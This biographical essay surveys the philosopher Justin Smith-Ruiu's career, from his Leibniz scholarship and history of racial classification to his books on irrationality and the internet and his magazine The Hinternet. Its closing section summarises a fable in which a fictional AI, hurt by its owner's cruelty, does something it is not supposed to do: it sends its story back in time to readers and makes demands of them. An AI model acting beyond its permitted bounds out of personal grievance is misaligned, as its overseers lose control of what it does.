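# Justin E. H. Smith (Justin Smith-Ruiu): from historian of early modern philosophy to essayist of the internet

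## How did he become a historian of early modern philosophy?

Justin Smith-Ruiu (born in Reno, Nevada, in 1972) is an American-Canadian philosopher and essayist who has worked in the United States, Canada and France. Until 2023 he published as Justin E. H. Smith. Philosophie.ch's online bibliography, *Justin Smith-Ruiu*, lists his publications from 1998 onward under the newer name and marks those that appeared under the older one. He built his academic reputation on the history of early modern philosophy, meaning European philosophy of roughly the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, from Descartes to Kant. He specialised in Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, and in what Leibniz and his contemporaries thought about animals, plants and human bodies. He later wrote books for general readers on reason and the internet.

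### From Slavic linguistics to Leibniz

Smith-Ruiu began by studying Russian. He spent the autumn of 1990 at Leningrad State University, and took a BA at the University of California, Davis, with honours in philosophy and highest honours in Slavic linguistics. His *Curriculum Vitæ*, which he drew up around 2007, lists 1992–1993 for Davis, but other accounts date the degree to 1994. His own record is the better guide, though its dates may refer to his enrolment rather than the diploma. In the spring of 1994 he was studying in Russia again, at Moscow State Pedagogical University.

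Smith turned down a fellowship from UCLA for doctoral work in Slavic linguistics and entered the philosophy department at Columbia University in 1994. He continued to work on Russian subjects for some time. He spent the summer of 1996 at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences on a project about Stalin and the law of the excluded middle (the principle that a statement is either true or false), and one of his first articles, in 1999, dealt with Stalin and Soviet philosophy of language.

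By then Smith-Ruiu was working mainly on Leibniz. He spent 1997–98 on a German fellowship at the University of Münster's Leibniz research centre, where scholars edit Leibniz's philosophical manuscripts. Leibniz published only a small part of what he wrote, so studying his views on a subject such as insect anatomy requires reading his letters and drafts, mostly in Latin and French. Columbia awarded Smith-Ruiu the PhD on 15 April 2000 for a dissertation titled *Leibniz, Microscopy, and the Metaphysics of Composite Substance*.

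His first permanent job was at Miami University in Oxford, Ohio, where he taught from 2000 to 2003. He then moved to Concordia University in Montreal as an assistant professor and became an associate professor in 2006. In Montreal he founded a workshop on the history of philosophy and science, and in 2004 he ran a conference on Leibniz's *New Essays* with Catherine Wilson and François Duchesneau, later his co-editor. He also edited *The Problem of Animal Generation in Early Modern Philosophy* (2006), a collection on how philosophers from Descartes to Kant explained reproduction. He spent 2007–08 in Berlin on a research fellowship. On his CV from that time, he describes himself as finishing a book called *Leibniz's Biological Metaphysics*, presumably an earlier version of *Divine Machines*, which Princeton University Press published in 2011.

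Smith-Ruiu moved to Paris in about 2013. In *Out on Their Ears*, his response to an American academic scandal of 2018, he writes that he had arrived five years earlier. In *A Five-Year Report*, he writes that he had been a professor of philosophy and a *fonctionnaire*, or civil servant, in the city for five years. The Collège de France's *Justin E. H. Smith*, a short biography from 2017, lists him in the department of history and philosophy of science at Université Paris Diderot (Paris 7) and in its history of science laboratory, SPHERE. Paris Diderot has since become part of Université Paris Cité.

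No dated source confirms that he still holds the post in 2026, but there is no sign that he has left. In April 2025, Smith-Ruiu announced in *The Death of the University*, an essay for his online magazine The Hinternet, that he was "done presenting" his academic record "as a valid document". He admitted that he could not tell whether he was protesting against the destruction of the modern university or taking part in it. RealClearBooks' *An Interview With Justin Smith-Ruiu* still placed him at Université Paris Cité in July 2025, though the essay sounds like a farewell.

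### What makes a living body one thing?

The title of the dissertation joins a scientific instrument to a problem in metaphysics, and the connection takes some explaining.

A pile of stones is one thing only in the sense that someone finds it convenient to count it as one. A horse also has parts, but most people would say that it is one thing in its own right, whether or not anyone is counting. Descartes had made this hard to defend. He held that the essence of body is extension, or taking up space, and he treated animals as machines with no soul. Whatever takes up space has parts, which have parts in turn. On his account, a horse is a very intricate pile of parts, and so is each of its organs.

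Leibniz thought this account was incomplete, because if everything is a collection of further collections, with no real unit anywhere, it is unclear what there is to collect. For part of his answer, he revived the view of Aristotle and the medieval schools that a living thing consists of matter and a form that makes the matter into one being (hylomorphism). He used the term "composite substance" for a living body that has parts but counts as one real thing because it has a soul or something like a soul.

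Scholars dispute how long Leibniz held this view. In his late writings he describes the world in terms of monads, simple substances without parts, and scholars disagree about whether living bodies remain substances in that picture or become mere appearances. Several of Smith-Ruiu's early articles belong to this debate, including "On the Fate of Composite Substances After 1704" and "Leibniz's Hylomorphic Monad".

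Microscopes became relevant because of a second difficulty, explaining how animals begin. Many seventeenth-century natural philosophers (who studied nature before philosophy and the sciences became separate disciplines) wanted to explain everything in bodies by matter and motion. They could plausibly explain how an existing animal walks or digests. It was much harder to explain how a shapeless fluid turns into a foal, because the laws of motion seemed unlikely to produce one.

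Then observations made through lenses suggested a solution. The Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek saw tiny moving creatures in semen. His countryman Jan Swammerdam studied the metamorphosis of insects and concluded that the adult is already present, folded up, inside the larva. If so, perhaps no animal is ever formed from scratch. According to this theory, known as preformation, the animal exists beforehand in miniature and only has to grow.

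Leibniz went beyond the observations. Jeffrey McDonough (2012) explains in his review of *Divine Machines* that, for Leibniz, only God can create or destroy a living creature. What people call birth is the rapid enlargement of an animal that already existed, and what they call death is a rapid shrinking. This also helps with the problem of unity, because if animals never really begin, a heap of matter never has to turn into a single being.

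But an animal can survive such changes only if it has an unusual kind of body, which Leibniz called a natural machine. A wheel in a clock is made for a purpose, but the brass in the wheel is just brass, so the clockmaker's design stops at some point. Leibniz held that the design of a living body never stops, because every organic body contains smaller organic bodies without end, and these are machines too. He also called such bodies divine machines, because only an infinite craftsman could make one, and Smith-Ruiu took that phrase for his title.

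The idea let Leibniz distinguish living things from artefacts without adding a special life force. The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth had proposed that immaterial "plastic natures" shape and guide living bodies. Leibniz did not need them because he held that every change in an organic body, miracles aside, has a mechanical cause. But infinite complexity does not by itself make the body one thing, so he still relied on the immaterial nature that goes with each organic body to explain its unity. Under his doctrine of pre-established harmony, God has arranged soul and body so that each follows its own laws and the two always agree, without the soul moving the body.

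### *Divine Machines* and its critics

In *Divine Machines*, Smith-Ruiu argues that many of Leibniz's central doctrines developed together with the life sciences of his day, and so shouldn't be read as pure metaphysics with a few decorative remarks about microscopes. He defines those sciences broadly, including alchemy, medicine, taxonomy and the study of fossils.

The book opens with Leibniz's work on medicine. He wrote a treatise on the ipecacuanha root, a purgative, and proposed that doctors form orders, like the clergy, and work to prevent illness as well as cure it. Smith-Ruiu then turns to "animal economy", the study of how an animal's organs work together for the animal's own ends. An animal takes in food, converts it into motion and reproduces, and Leibniz was willing to call it, in a sense, a perpetual motion machine. Smith-Ruiu next follows Leibniz's shift in interest to "subtle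 anatomy", which concerns bodily structures too small to see with the naked eye and includes natural machines.

One of his more original suggestions is that microscopes changed how people thought about parasites. People had generally regarded one creature living inside another as abnormal and harmful, but microscopes showed that it might be common and harmless. Once people were used to that idea, they could more easily imagine that an animal's body is normally full of other living bodies.

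McDonough, who teaches at Harvard, called the book groundbreaking and recommended it to historians and philosophers. His main objection is to the claim that the doctrine of worlds within worlds "was inspired by microscopy from the very beginning". Leibniz insisted that one could have foreseen microscopic animals by reasoning, much as Democritus had guessed at the unseen stars of the Milky Way before there were telescopes. He also had arguments for the doctrine that don't rely on biology. Motion in a completely full universe requires that matter be divided to infinity, and metaphysical principles require that every part of matter consist of organic unities, so every part must contain infinitely many of them. Besides, although a microscope can reveal small animals in unexpected places, it cannot show that every animal consists entirely of smaller ones without end. McDonough therefore thinks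 it more charitable to say that Leibniz welcomed the discoveries as additional support for a view he held mainly on other grounds.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that microscopy *justified* the doctrine. It is weaker as an account of where the doctrine came from, because an observation can suggest an idea that it could never prove, and philosophers often find their cleanest arguments after they have reached the conclusion. The chronology does favor Smith-Ruiu. Reports of "minute invisible insects" go back to 1647, well before Leibniz's first philosophical writings in the mid-1660s, so the young Leibniz could have known of them. But this doesn't show that they inspired him, and on this point McDonough's caution seems right.

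Other links in the book are less convincing. Smith-Ruiu suggests that pre-established harmony is ultimately rooted in a parallel that Leibniz saw between medicine, which cares for the body, and theology, which cares for the soul. McDonough replies that a proposal to organise doctors like priests is a weak basis for the thesis that mind and body never act on each other. Smith-Ruiu also says that Leibniz gave little weight to the old belief that a pregnant woman's imagination can mark her child, because it conflicts with pre-established harmony. McDonough is unconvinced, since that doctrine rules out real causal influence between any two created things, including billiard balls, and so gives no particular reason to reject this case. More generally, he complains, a little apologetically, that the book sometimes has too much historical detail and does not always separate the significant facts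 from the curiosities.

Smith-Ruiu stayed with the subject in *The Leibniz-Stahl Controversy* (2016), a critical edition and translation he prepared with Duchesneau for Yale University Press. Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician and chemist who taught at Halle, believed that the soul actively preserves the body from decay. Leibniz joked that this gave the soul the job that salt does in a ham, and he thought a natural machine did not need such interference.

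Editing of this sort has low standing in many American philosophy departments, but Smith-Ruiu defends it in his 2019 essay *Ecstatic Rationalism*. He argues that editing and translating a forgotten author is a real contribution to philosophy because it keeps alternatives available that a later age may want. He appeals to Aristotle, who told his students not to turn away from the humbler animals, and to Leibniz, who complained in a letter of 1698 that people blamed him for leaving mathematics to study perishable things such as history and laws. Smith-Ruiu considers facts about jellyfish part of a philosopher's real work rather than a preliminary to it.

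### The origins of racial classification

Leibniz's views on species take up a chapter of *Divine Machines*. During a stay at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2011, Smith-Ruiu turned from the classification of animals to the classification of human beings. The Institute's *Justin Erik Halldór Smith* describes his project there as a study of how early modern philosophy responded to the plants, peoples and systems of knowledge that Europeans met in the age of exploration. The project led to *Nature, Human Nature, and Human Difference* (2015).

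Historians commonly trace the modern idea of race to the Enlightenment and connect it with slavery and colonial conquest. Smith-Ruiu does not deny the connection, but he adds an earlier intellectual cause. Pierce (2016), reviewing *Nature, Human Nature, and Human Difference*, identifies its central thesis as one about "naturalizing" the human being. As long as philosophers believed that an immaterial soul makes someone human, they could infer nothing about a person's capacity to reason from how that person's body looked. Once they saw humans as natural creatures like any others, it began to seem reasonable to classify people by their visible features, as one classifies animals, and to infer their abilities from the classification.

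The history of the word fits this account. In French, *race* was at first mainly a term of animal husbandry meaning "breed". A breeder knows that animals of one species can differ greatly and still produce fertile offspring together. This was relevant to people only for those who placed humans within nature, and it gave them a ready-made way to describe human variety.

Drawing on cognitive psychology, Smith-Ruiu argues that people everywhere divide one another into kinds and credit each kind with an essence. The modern addition, he argues, was the assumption that the relevant differences are physical. He also finds very few early modern authors who held a thoroughgoing theory of racial essences. The pressure for such a theory came more from a wider public that already believed in races and wanted scientific support for that belief.

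Much of the argument concerns two figures, one of whom is Leibniz. He had read François Bernier, the French traveller often named as the first to use "race" for groups of people with a certain physical appearance. Guilmette explains in her review of *Nature, Human Nature, and Human Difference* that the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach later found Leibniz's notes on Bernier and mistook a summary for an endorsement. Smith-Ruiu holds that Leibniz in fact disagreed with Bernier, since he thought all humans equal in having rational souls. But Leibniz also drew up a scheme to seize an island near the African coast and train "warrior slaves" there. Smith-Ruiu points out that the scheme was not based on any idea of racial inferiority. This is true but less significant than it may seem, because Europeans of that time usually justified slavery by religion and seldom by race.

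The other figure is Anton Wilhelm Amo, who was born in West Africa around 1703, came to Germany as a small child in the possession of a duke, and became a philosopher. When he defended his dissertation in 1734, the rector of the University of Wittenberg added a letter that praised Africa's "natural genius" and placed him in a line of African authors that included Augustine. By 1747 a popular poem was mocking him for loving a white woman, and he went back to Africa. Smith-Ruiu sees Amo's life as spanning a change in German academic culture, where belief in the natural inferiority of Black people was predominant within a few decades of his departure. Amo's philosophy also connects to Smith-Ruiu's earlier work, because Smith-Ruiu reads it as partly an attack on the followers of Stahl. In 2020 he and Stephen Menn published an edition of Amo's dissertations on mind and body.

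Guilmette raises a doubt about the thesis. If dualism protected human equality, philosophers who rejected it should have been more dangerous. Spinoza rejected it completely, and Smith-Ruiu mentions him only for a remark in a letter. Yet a number of feminist and "post-humanist" philosophers have used Spinoza to argue nearly the reverse, that setting humanity apart from nature encourages people to dominate whoever seems closer to it. Smith-Ruiu does not engage with their work. His evidence that naturalists built racial categories once they had placed humans among the animals can hold up despite this objection. But the objection casts doubt on the suggestion that the older belief in a separate soul kept people safe, and Leibniz's island is an awkward case for that suggestion too.

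Guilmette also disputes how Smith-Ruiu wants to use the history. He compares race with witches and with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, and asks why people cannot drop the word "race" as they stopped believing in those. He suggests "ethnie" as a replacement. Guilmette agrees that race is a biological falsehood but calls it a fiction in a stronger sense, one that has shaped institutions and the way people live, and she doubts that changing the word would take away its power. Smith-Ruiu partly answers this in the book, where he calls such categories "historical kinds" and says that people should challenge them in the archives as well as through experiment and conceptual analysis. His answer gives a good reason to study where a category came from but leaves open how anyone would get rid of it.

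## How did his books move from Leibniz to the internet?

While preparing his book on racial classification, Smith-Ruiu also wrote about the subject for newspaper readers. In February 2013 The New York Times published his essay "The Enlightenment's 'Race' Problem, and Ours", which brought Anton Wilhelm Amo's story to a general audience. After gunmen killed staff of the satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris in January 2015, Smith-Ruiu began to argue that a free society should defend humour before anything else. Harper's Magazine published his piece "The Joke" that April. He later used some of his journalism in his books, which he also began to write for general readers.

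### Who counts as a philosopher?

In *The Philosopher: A History in Six Types* (2016), Smith-Ruiu asks what people at different times and places have expected a philosopher to be. He doubts that the modern professor is the standard for judging the others. According to a review in The Nation, he looks for philosophy in ritual, myth and astronomy as well as in works called philosophy.

The Chronicle of Higher Education briefly describes each of his six types of philosopher. The Curiosa works where natural science and philosophy overlap. The Sage has absorbed a culture thoroughly and criticises it from within, while the Gadfly attacks it with parody and invective. The Ascetic gives up wealth, honour and pleasure for goodness and simplicity. The Mandarin is the professional academic, especially in the English-speaking world, and the Courtier tells powerful people convenient untruths.

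One of the book's examples comes from his own life. Open Letters Monthly's *Socrates of Amazonia* recounts how Smith-Ruiu, short of money, sold philosophical conversations to tourists in Paris cafés and helped them pretend to be Sartre or Simone de Beauvoir. Other philosophers were appalled. Salaried professors are also paid for philosophy, so the objection cannot be to payment alone. The critics seem to have objected to what the tourists were buying, which assumes an answer to the question the book asks.

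Christopher Hamilton, in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece quoted by the bookseller Tertulia, called the book "honest and open-minded" and wished that more philosophy were as generous. Others wanted a firmer argument. According to *Lovers of Wisdom* in the Washington Examiner, the types overlap, can seem arbitrary and would not easily accommodate most famous philosophers. Leibniz, for example, studied fossils like a Curiosus but also spent his career in the service of the dukes of Hanover. This matters little if the types are only a way to recover neglected ideas of what philosophy is, but it means that they cannot settle who counts as a philosopher. Martin Cohen, in *Thoughts that stick in the mind*, complained that Smith-Ruiu's big idea, that the people who define philosophy are those who insist on standing outside it, "is left hanging".

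### Does reason produce its opposite?

*Irrationality: A History of the Dark Side of Reason* (2019) began as a book about animals. Smith-Ruiu told New Humanist that he had wanted to update Girolamo Rorario, a sixteenth-century author who argued that animals often use reason better than humans do. In the published book, which has a much wider subject, he argues that people cannot eliminate irrationality, and that trying to do so is itself irrational and tends to end in an outbreak of irrationality.

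He opens with the legend of Hippasus, a follower of Pythagoras. The Pythagoreans believed that whole numbers and their ratios explained the structure of the world. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. According to the legend, Hippasus told outsiders about this, and his fellow Pythagoreans killed him on a boat. Smith-Ruiu thinks it almost certainly never happened, but he finds the same pattern throughout history. A movement commits itself to an ideal, discovers something within itself that contradicts it, and lapses into the opposite.

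The word "irrational" has two meanings in this story. The number √2 is irrational only in the sense that it is not a ratio of whole numbers, while killing a man for mentioning it is irrational in the sense of unreasonable. Greek mathematicians accommodated the discovery in a reasoned theory of such magnitudes, which Euclid preserved.

The rest of the book applies the word even more broadly, to dreams, art, jokes, flat-earth theory, the fear of flying and the inability to believe in one's own death. Smith-Ruiu also writes of "structural irrationality", by which he means badly designed institutions such as gerrymandered voting districts. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, found it rather bold to write about irrationality "without even sketching an account of what rationality might consist of". Max Weber, for example, distinguished between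 reasoning about the means to an end and reasoning about whether the end is worth having. A bureaucrat who efficiently organises a massacre is rational only in the first way. Without such a distinction, it is hard to tell whether reason has turned into its opposite or one sort of reason was missing from the start.

Appiah draws his own distinction, between the reasonable and the rational. His father, like most Asante of his generation, believed in invisible spirits and avoided bush meat because he had learned that the spirits required it. This was reasonable, because nobody around him gave him cause for doubt, but it was not rational, because there are no such spirits. Appiah concludes that rationality depends largely on how a society organises inquiry. If he is right, a history of individual folly leaves out much of the subject.

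Both main reviewers also attacked the thesis itself. In *Ornamental Thinking*, Evan Selinger (2019) asked who actually wants to purge the world of irrationality. He suspected a straw man, because what many people want is the much weaker goal of others behaving rationally more often. Appiah similarly argued that the political efforts Smith-Ruiu has in mind are mostly attempts to manage unreason, and that a better voting system doesn't have to make voters less reasonable. Some of Smith-Ruiu's cases are harder for the reviewers to answer. He sees a real line of descent from the philosophical spirit of the Enlightenment to the Bolsheviks and the Khmer Rouge. These cases support a warning about attempts to remake a whole society, but they do not show that reason turns into its opposite "as if by some natural law", as he puts it.

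The historical scheme also has a weakness. Smith-Ruiu pairs the Enlightenment with a Counter-Enlightenment, in which he places the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder near the beginning of a road to fascism. But Appiah compares Herder with Voltaire, a hero of the Enlightenment, and Herder looks more enlightened. Voltaire wrote that Jews were born fanatics and that Black people were barely human, and he despised democracy. Herder wanted full citizenship for Jews, defended the humanity of Africans and favoured republics.

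Selinger partly blamed the book's construction. Several chapters more or less reprint opinion pieces, and Smith-Ruiu calls his examples "instructive ornamentations" instead of building them into one argument. The chapters can therefore contradict each other. In the chapter on jokes, he defends a *Charlie Hebdo* cartoon that jokes that a dying rock singer's hospital machines have turned him to techno. He argues that the cartoonist must know he could soon be in the same position. In the chapter on death, he says that he cannot fully grasp his own mortality and suspects that others cannot either.

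### What the internet does to attention

*Irrationality* already had a chapter on the internet, which Smith-Ruiu blamed for destroying newspapers, universities and democracy, among other things. After submitting the manuscript, he took the complaint further in a blog post, "It's All Over", which The Point published in January 2019. He argued that recommendation software reduces people to their past choices, that people have started to behave like the software, and that online they can only show solidarity or offer a hostile cliché. Selinger replied that everyone knew this already. But the essay found many readers and grew into *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is* (2022).

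By "the internet" Smith-Ruiu mostly means social media. He had already used dial-up message boards in the 1980s, according to Australian Book Review's *Hope in affliction*. In *Highlights from 'The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is'*, Belshaw lists four charges the book makes against the internet: it is addictive and so makes its users less free, its algorithms distort their lives, the public has hardly any democratic oversight of the platforms, and the whole system serves as a device for surveillance.

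Smith-Ruiu bases the charge of addiction on a theory of attention. Drawing on authors from the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa to William James, he treats sustained attention as a moral capacity, closely tied to memory and empathy. Platforms profit by breaking it into short pieces. He admits that in one year he spent more time scrolling through Twitter than reading literature. He calls this both his own moral failure and a wrong that others did to him for profit.

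An algorithm is just a step-by-step procedure, and Smith-Ruiu calls it intrinsically neither good nor bad in an interview condensed in Slashdot's *A Professor Warns the Internet 'is Not What You Think It Is'*. The trouble comes when companies use algorithms to organise social life. A platform records what people click on and shows them more of it. People also see which of their posts earn approval and write more like them. Smith-Ruiu writes that "your individuality warps into a brand", in a passage quoted by Green (2022) in *The Demons Are Not What You Think They Are*. He thinks people eventually come to see themselves as the sets of data points that platforms treat them as.

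Michael Eby (2022), in *The Sophist Network*, objects to almost every part of this. He argues that social media is only a small part of the internet, which also includes warehouses, server farms, delivery apps and the people who work for them, and he notes that the word "capitalism" never appears in the book. He also denies that attention is the basis of a new economy, because platforms depend on advertising, which other businesses must earn the money to buy. This is a good answer to Smith-Ruiu's claim that data has replaced labour as the driver of the main economy, but a weaker one to his claim that platforms harvest attention, since attention is what advertisers pay for. Eby also asks what Smith-Ruiu would have against a Facebook that charged a subscription and carried no advertisements. Smith-Ruiu's targets include Spotify, which earns most of its money from subscriptions, so advertising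 cannot be his only complaint.

### Leibniz's calculating machines

Smith-Ruiu dates the hope behind the internet to 1678 and the end of that hope to 2011. The first date refers to Leibniz, who wanted philosophers who disagreed to be able to say "let us calculate" and settle the dispute that way. He imagined a language in which every simple concept had its own number and the number for a complex concept was the product of the numbers for its parts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as a rational animal, is 6. Dividing 6 by 2 leaves no remainder, which shows that all humans are animals.

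The scheme needs a complete and agreed list of simple concepts, which nobody has produced, and people who argue about justice usually disagree about the definitions before any calculation can begin. In *Irrationality*, Smith-Ruiu was impatient with modern versions of the scheme. The Irish Times article *Why there will never be a cure for irrationality* describes the book as a plea to give up the fantasy of a master algorithm that settles all arguments. Three years later he was more sympathetic, and treated the hope behind the scheme as a valuable one that the platforms had betrayed.

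He could do so partly because Leibniz never thought calculation was the whole of thinking. Leibniz also designed a geared calculator, and he insisted that it did not think. The essayist Sam Kriss, in his review for the magazine Damage, which P2P Foundation's *Historical Prototypes for the Internet* reproduces at length, explains that Leibniz considered adding and subtracting drudgery, and that a machine that took them over would leave people free for real thought. Kriss sees the opposite today, when software chooses people's music and lovers while they spend their days calculating their own interests.

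The difference between calculating and thinking also matters for the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. If advanced civilisations could simulate their ancestors in detail and often did, simulated people would vastly outnumber the others, and anyone who could not tell which they were should bet on being simulated. Bostrom concludes that one of three things is very probably true: almost no civilisation becomes able to run such simulations, almost none that can run them does, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument assumes that running the right program produces a mind with experiences. Leibniz gives a reason to doubt this in the *Monadology*, where he imagines a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception.

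Smith-Ruiu's other objection is historical, and its bluntest statement is in *The Great Subduction* (Hinternet Editorial Board, 2024), an essay in the online magazine he founded. The essay argues that people model reality on whatever they value most, so herders have seen the cosmos as a bull, and others as a chariot or a clock. A generation that grew up on arcade games, and now collects points for its posts, finds it natural to think the world is a computer game. This may well explain why the idea is popular, but it does not refute Bostrom, because an argument can be sound even if people like it for bad reasons. The doubt about conscious programs is the stronger objection, though it depends on a view of the mind that Bostrom does not share.

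### Snails, whales and looms

In most of the book, Smith-Ruiu argues that networks are far older than computers. Sperm whales click to each other across great distances, male moths detect the scent of distant females, and sagebrush releases chemical signals. He writes that telecommunication in the living world is "more likely the norm than the exception". In his view, our species produces the internet much as fungi produce their threads.

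People also imagined such networks long before they could build them. In 1850 the Frenchman Jules Allix publicised a telegraph made of snails, which supposedly stayed in sympathy after mating, however far apart they were. Touching a snail in Paris would make its partner stir in America, and each pair would stand for a letter, so an operator could spell out a message. The telegraph did not work, but Smith-Ruiu cares that somebody wanted it and could describe what it would do.

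Smith has a better case in the loom that Joseph Marie Jacquard developed in the early 1800s. Each punched card controlled one row of the pattern, so a weaver could change the design by changing the cards. Charles Babbage borrowed the cards for his Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose calculating machine, and Ada Lovelace saw that such an engine might do much more than arithmetic. In this case one machine led to the next, whereas the examples of the whales and the snails show only a resemblance. Eby is right that "network" means very little once it covers any communication between any two things. He is also right that the story of the loom is standard history of computing.

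William Davies (2022), in *Where the internet went wrong*, liked the book more. He found its complaints familiar but freshly put. He enjoyed the account of old inventions but could not always see what they had to do with the companies that now run the internet, and this unclear connection is the book's main difficulty. Smith-Ruiu can hold, without contradiction, that the network is ancient and the business model new, and he allows for "a sudden acceleration". But then the business model caused the damage, and four centuries of precedents cannot explain it.

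Kriss rejected the continuity altogether. In passages that Slashdot's *Is Social Media Training Us to Please a Machine?* quotes, he calls the internet a serious break with the past and "a poison". He argues that every post receives an instant score, so almost everyone ends up saying what the machine rewards, a problem whales don't have. He preferred the alarm of "It's All Over". Green answered that people were cruel before they went online, and cited a country walk he had spent gossiping about people he admired. The example shows that malice predates the internet, but it doesn't answer Kriss's point about scores, because nobody was scoring the gossip.

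Smith-Ruiu finds hope in Wikipedia, which he describes as coming close to the dream of the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*. It is huge, popular and free of most of the faults he lists. It also sells no advertising and pays no one for attention, which suggests that money matters more than he allows. Eby complains that Smith-Ruiu never explains why Twitter, and not Wikipedia, became the model for everyone else.

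### Who should control the platforms?

In 2022, Smith-Ruiu opposed having governments remedy any lack of democratic oversight of the platforms. According to *The Great Subduction*, he argued that the technology companies are exploitative pirates and that only state control of the internet would be worse. The essay appeared in December 2024 under the name of the magazine's editorial board, which calls him "one among us" and describes his position as broadly left-libertarian.

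The Hinternet Editorial Board maintains that position. It criticizes the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who in *Technofeudalism* (2023) wants states to take over the social media companies. Under his plan, users could move to another platform and keep their followers, because everyone would have a single online identity issued by the government. The editors compare this identity to the internal passports of the Soviet Union, but they concede that public ownership would probably bring "desperately needed reforms", such as making the algorithms open to inspection.

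That concession weakens their case more than they acknowledge. A law could force companies to disclose how they rank posts without nationalising them or issuing identity numbers. Davies, who reviewed the book alongside a socialist proposal for public ownership, shared the worry about states and pointed out that the original public internet served the American military. He concluded that someone has to limit what any owner may do, which leads back to ordinary regulation. Smith-Ruiu's argument is much stronger against state ownership than against such regulation.

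But the diagnosis has become darker since 2022. Varoufakis compares internet users to serfs who work a lord's land. The editors reply that serfs at least do the farming, and that people today are closer to the cabbages and turnips. They call the system "posthuman capitalism", in which machines profit by farming humans, and they expect it to outlast nearly everything else. They offer their suggestions for protecting the older world only to paying subscribers.

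## What is The Hinternet, and why did his name change?

The Hinternet began as a one-man newsletter on Substack, a platform where writers publish by email and on the web and can charge for subscriptions. Smith-Ruiu dates the start to September 2020 in *The Substack Age* (2025), an essay on his first five years there, but to August in *A Year of Ordinary Time*, his review of 2023. A 2026 anniversary post in The Hinternet gives late August and also mentions rival theories that trace the publication to 1915, to an eighteenth-century missionary in Greenland and to the Renaissance occultist Heinrich Cornelius Agrippa.

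### From newsletter to magazine

Smith-Ruiu calls starting the newsletter probably the most consequential decision he ever made. He credits it with book deals, screenwriting and a nonprofit foundation, but he most values how the discipline of publishing regularly let him speak in his own voice. He thinks the older literary institutions have lost their power because writers no longer have to follow their rules. On Substack, he writes, "you really can do whatever you want", and people who still follow the old conventions have "an air of ancien-régime loyalism about them".

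This overstates the break, since book deals come from the old institutions and he lists them first among his rewards. He had also been less happy with the platform at the end of 2023, when he complained that subscribers would rather read about how novelists work than read fiction, and that an algorithmically chosen list of Substack's top five fiction items contained no fiction. He blamed the algorithms more than the readers. Anyone can publish an experimental story on the platform, but that does not bring it an audience. From the start of 2024 he put almost everything behind a paywall, because he thought he would write better and his subscribers would read better if they had all invested in the project.

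Smith-Ruiu says The Hinternet took on its present character in late summer 2024, as a cross between an online magazine and "an idiosyncratic personal art project". *The 6,069 Fictions of Justin Smith-Ruiu* (LaTorre, 2025) dates the change to 18 August, when three columnists he had invented joined. They were Hélène Le Goff, a Breton witch and the managing editor; Kenny Koontz, who was down and out on the West Coast; and Mary Cadwalladr, a Welsh music critic who rescued donkeys. In a fictional interview set in 2027, Smith-Ruiu tells the podcaster Ezra Klein that everyone on the masthead is a person, but that some are "more metaphysically robust than the others".

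The Hinternet's *Masthead* still lists them alongside living people. Le Goff is managing editor alongside David Lamb and Olivia Ward-Jackson. The contributing editors include Koontz, Cadwalladr, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and Sam Kriss, who had attacked Smith-Ruiu's 2022 book on the internet. A separate group of "Eternal Editors" includes Pliny the Elder, St Teresa of Ávila and Ralph Cudworth, the philosopher whose theory of plastic natures Leibniz rejected. A notice below the names describes The Hinternet as "a fictional publication, read exclusively by fictional characters".

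The contents are just as mixed. The Hinternet's *Sitemap* (2025) lists essays on universities and artificial intelligence, "Towards a Theory of Side-Eye", pieces in French, German and Russian, and a party for the magazine's 110th birthday.

### The new name

Smith-Ruiu announced his change of name in May 2023, in a post titled *"JEHS", RIP (2001-2023)*. He had adopted the initials "E. H." (for Erik Halldór) in 2001, when he was living in Cincinnati and strangers began phoning to ask whether he was the real Justin Smith. The city's football team, the Bengals, had recruited a defensive end of that name. Smith-Ruiu insisted on the initials for the next 22 years.

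That December, in *A Year of Ordinary Time*, he described his growing gratitude for his marriage and wrote that he had changed his name "in recognition of this great shift within me". LaTorre takes "Ruiu" to be the surname of Smith's wife, and adds that *ruiu* is Portuguese for "collapsed".

### A machine that thinks it is waking up

Smith-Ruiu considers his fiction part of his work as a philosopher. According to LaTorre, he follows the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze in thinking that philosophers create concepts, and he takes the aim "to speak truth by fabling" from a poem by Matthew Arnold.

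The narrator of his fable *All the Feels (Eels)*, published in January 2024, is a computer in the year 2027, a "Super-Affect-Rich Personal AI", or SARPAI. Its makers fed it jokes all day for months, and it repeated them without feeling anything. It had learned more than twenty thousand puns before it made one of its own, about a dentist who tells people to "buccal up" (buccal is the dentist's word for the cheek side of a tooth). It awoke in the middle of telling a joke, when a substance called gelastic oil leaked from a cartridge onto special fibres and it began to feel the joke as well as tell it. Until then it had no sense of being an "I". It knew trillions of facts about matters like the First Crusade but cared about none of them, and it doubts that there can be a self without caring.

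Music had no such effect on this machine. The trainers played it a Bach cello suite for hundreds of hours before giving up, although other machines of its generation had needed only eight to ten. They sold it at a humiliating discount to a penniless former philosophy professor with the initials JSR, who lives in a trailer in Red Bluff, California.

The machine adores him on sight. He asks for a funny joke about current issues, and it produces the kind chatbots wrote in 2023, such as one about a meme that goes to therapy because of its unresolved issues. He laughs too loudly. The machine works out that he is making fun of it, but its answers stay cheerful and polite, and only the reader sees the panic in the lines between them. Finally the owner loses patience and orders it to tell him the joke that first woke it up.

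LaTorre explains that the machine, hurt by his cruelty, decides to write the story and send it back in time to Smith-Ruiu's subscribers, which it isn't supposed to do. It demands that they listen to the Bach suite and "Tennessee Waltz", and gives them three polls to vote in. It also says it is feeling beauty and desire, although it has no cartridge for either.

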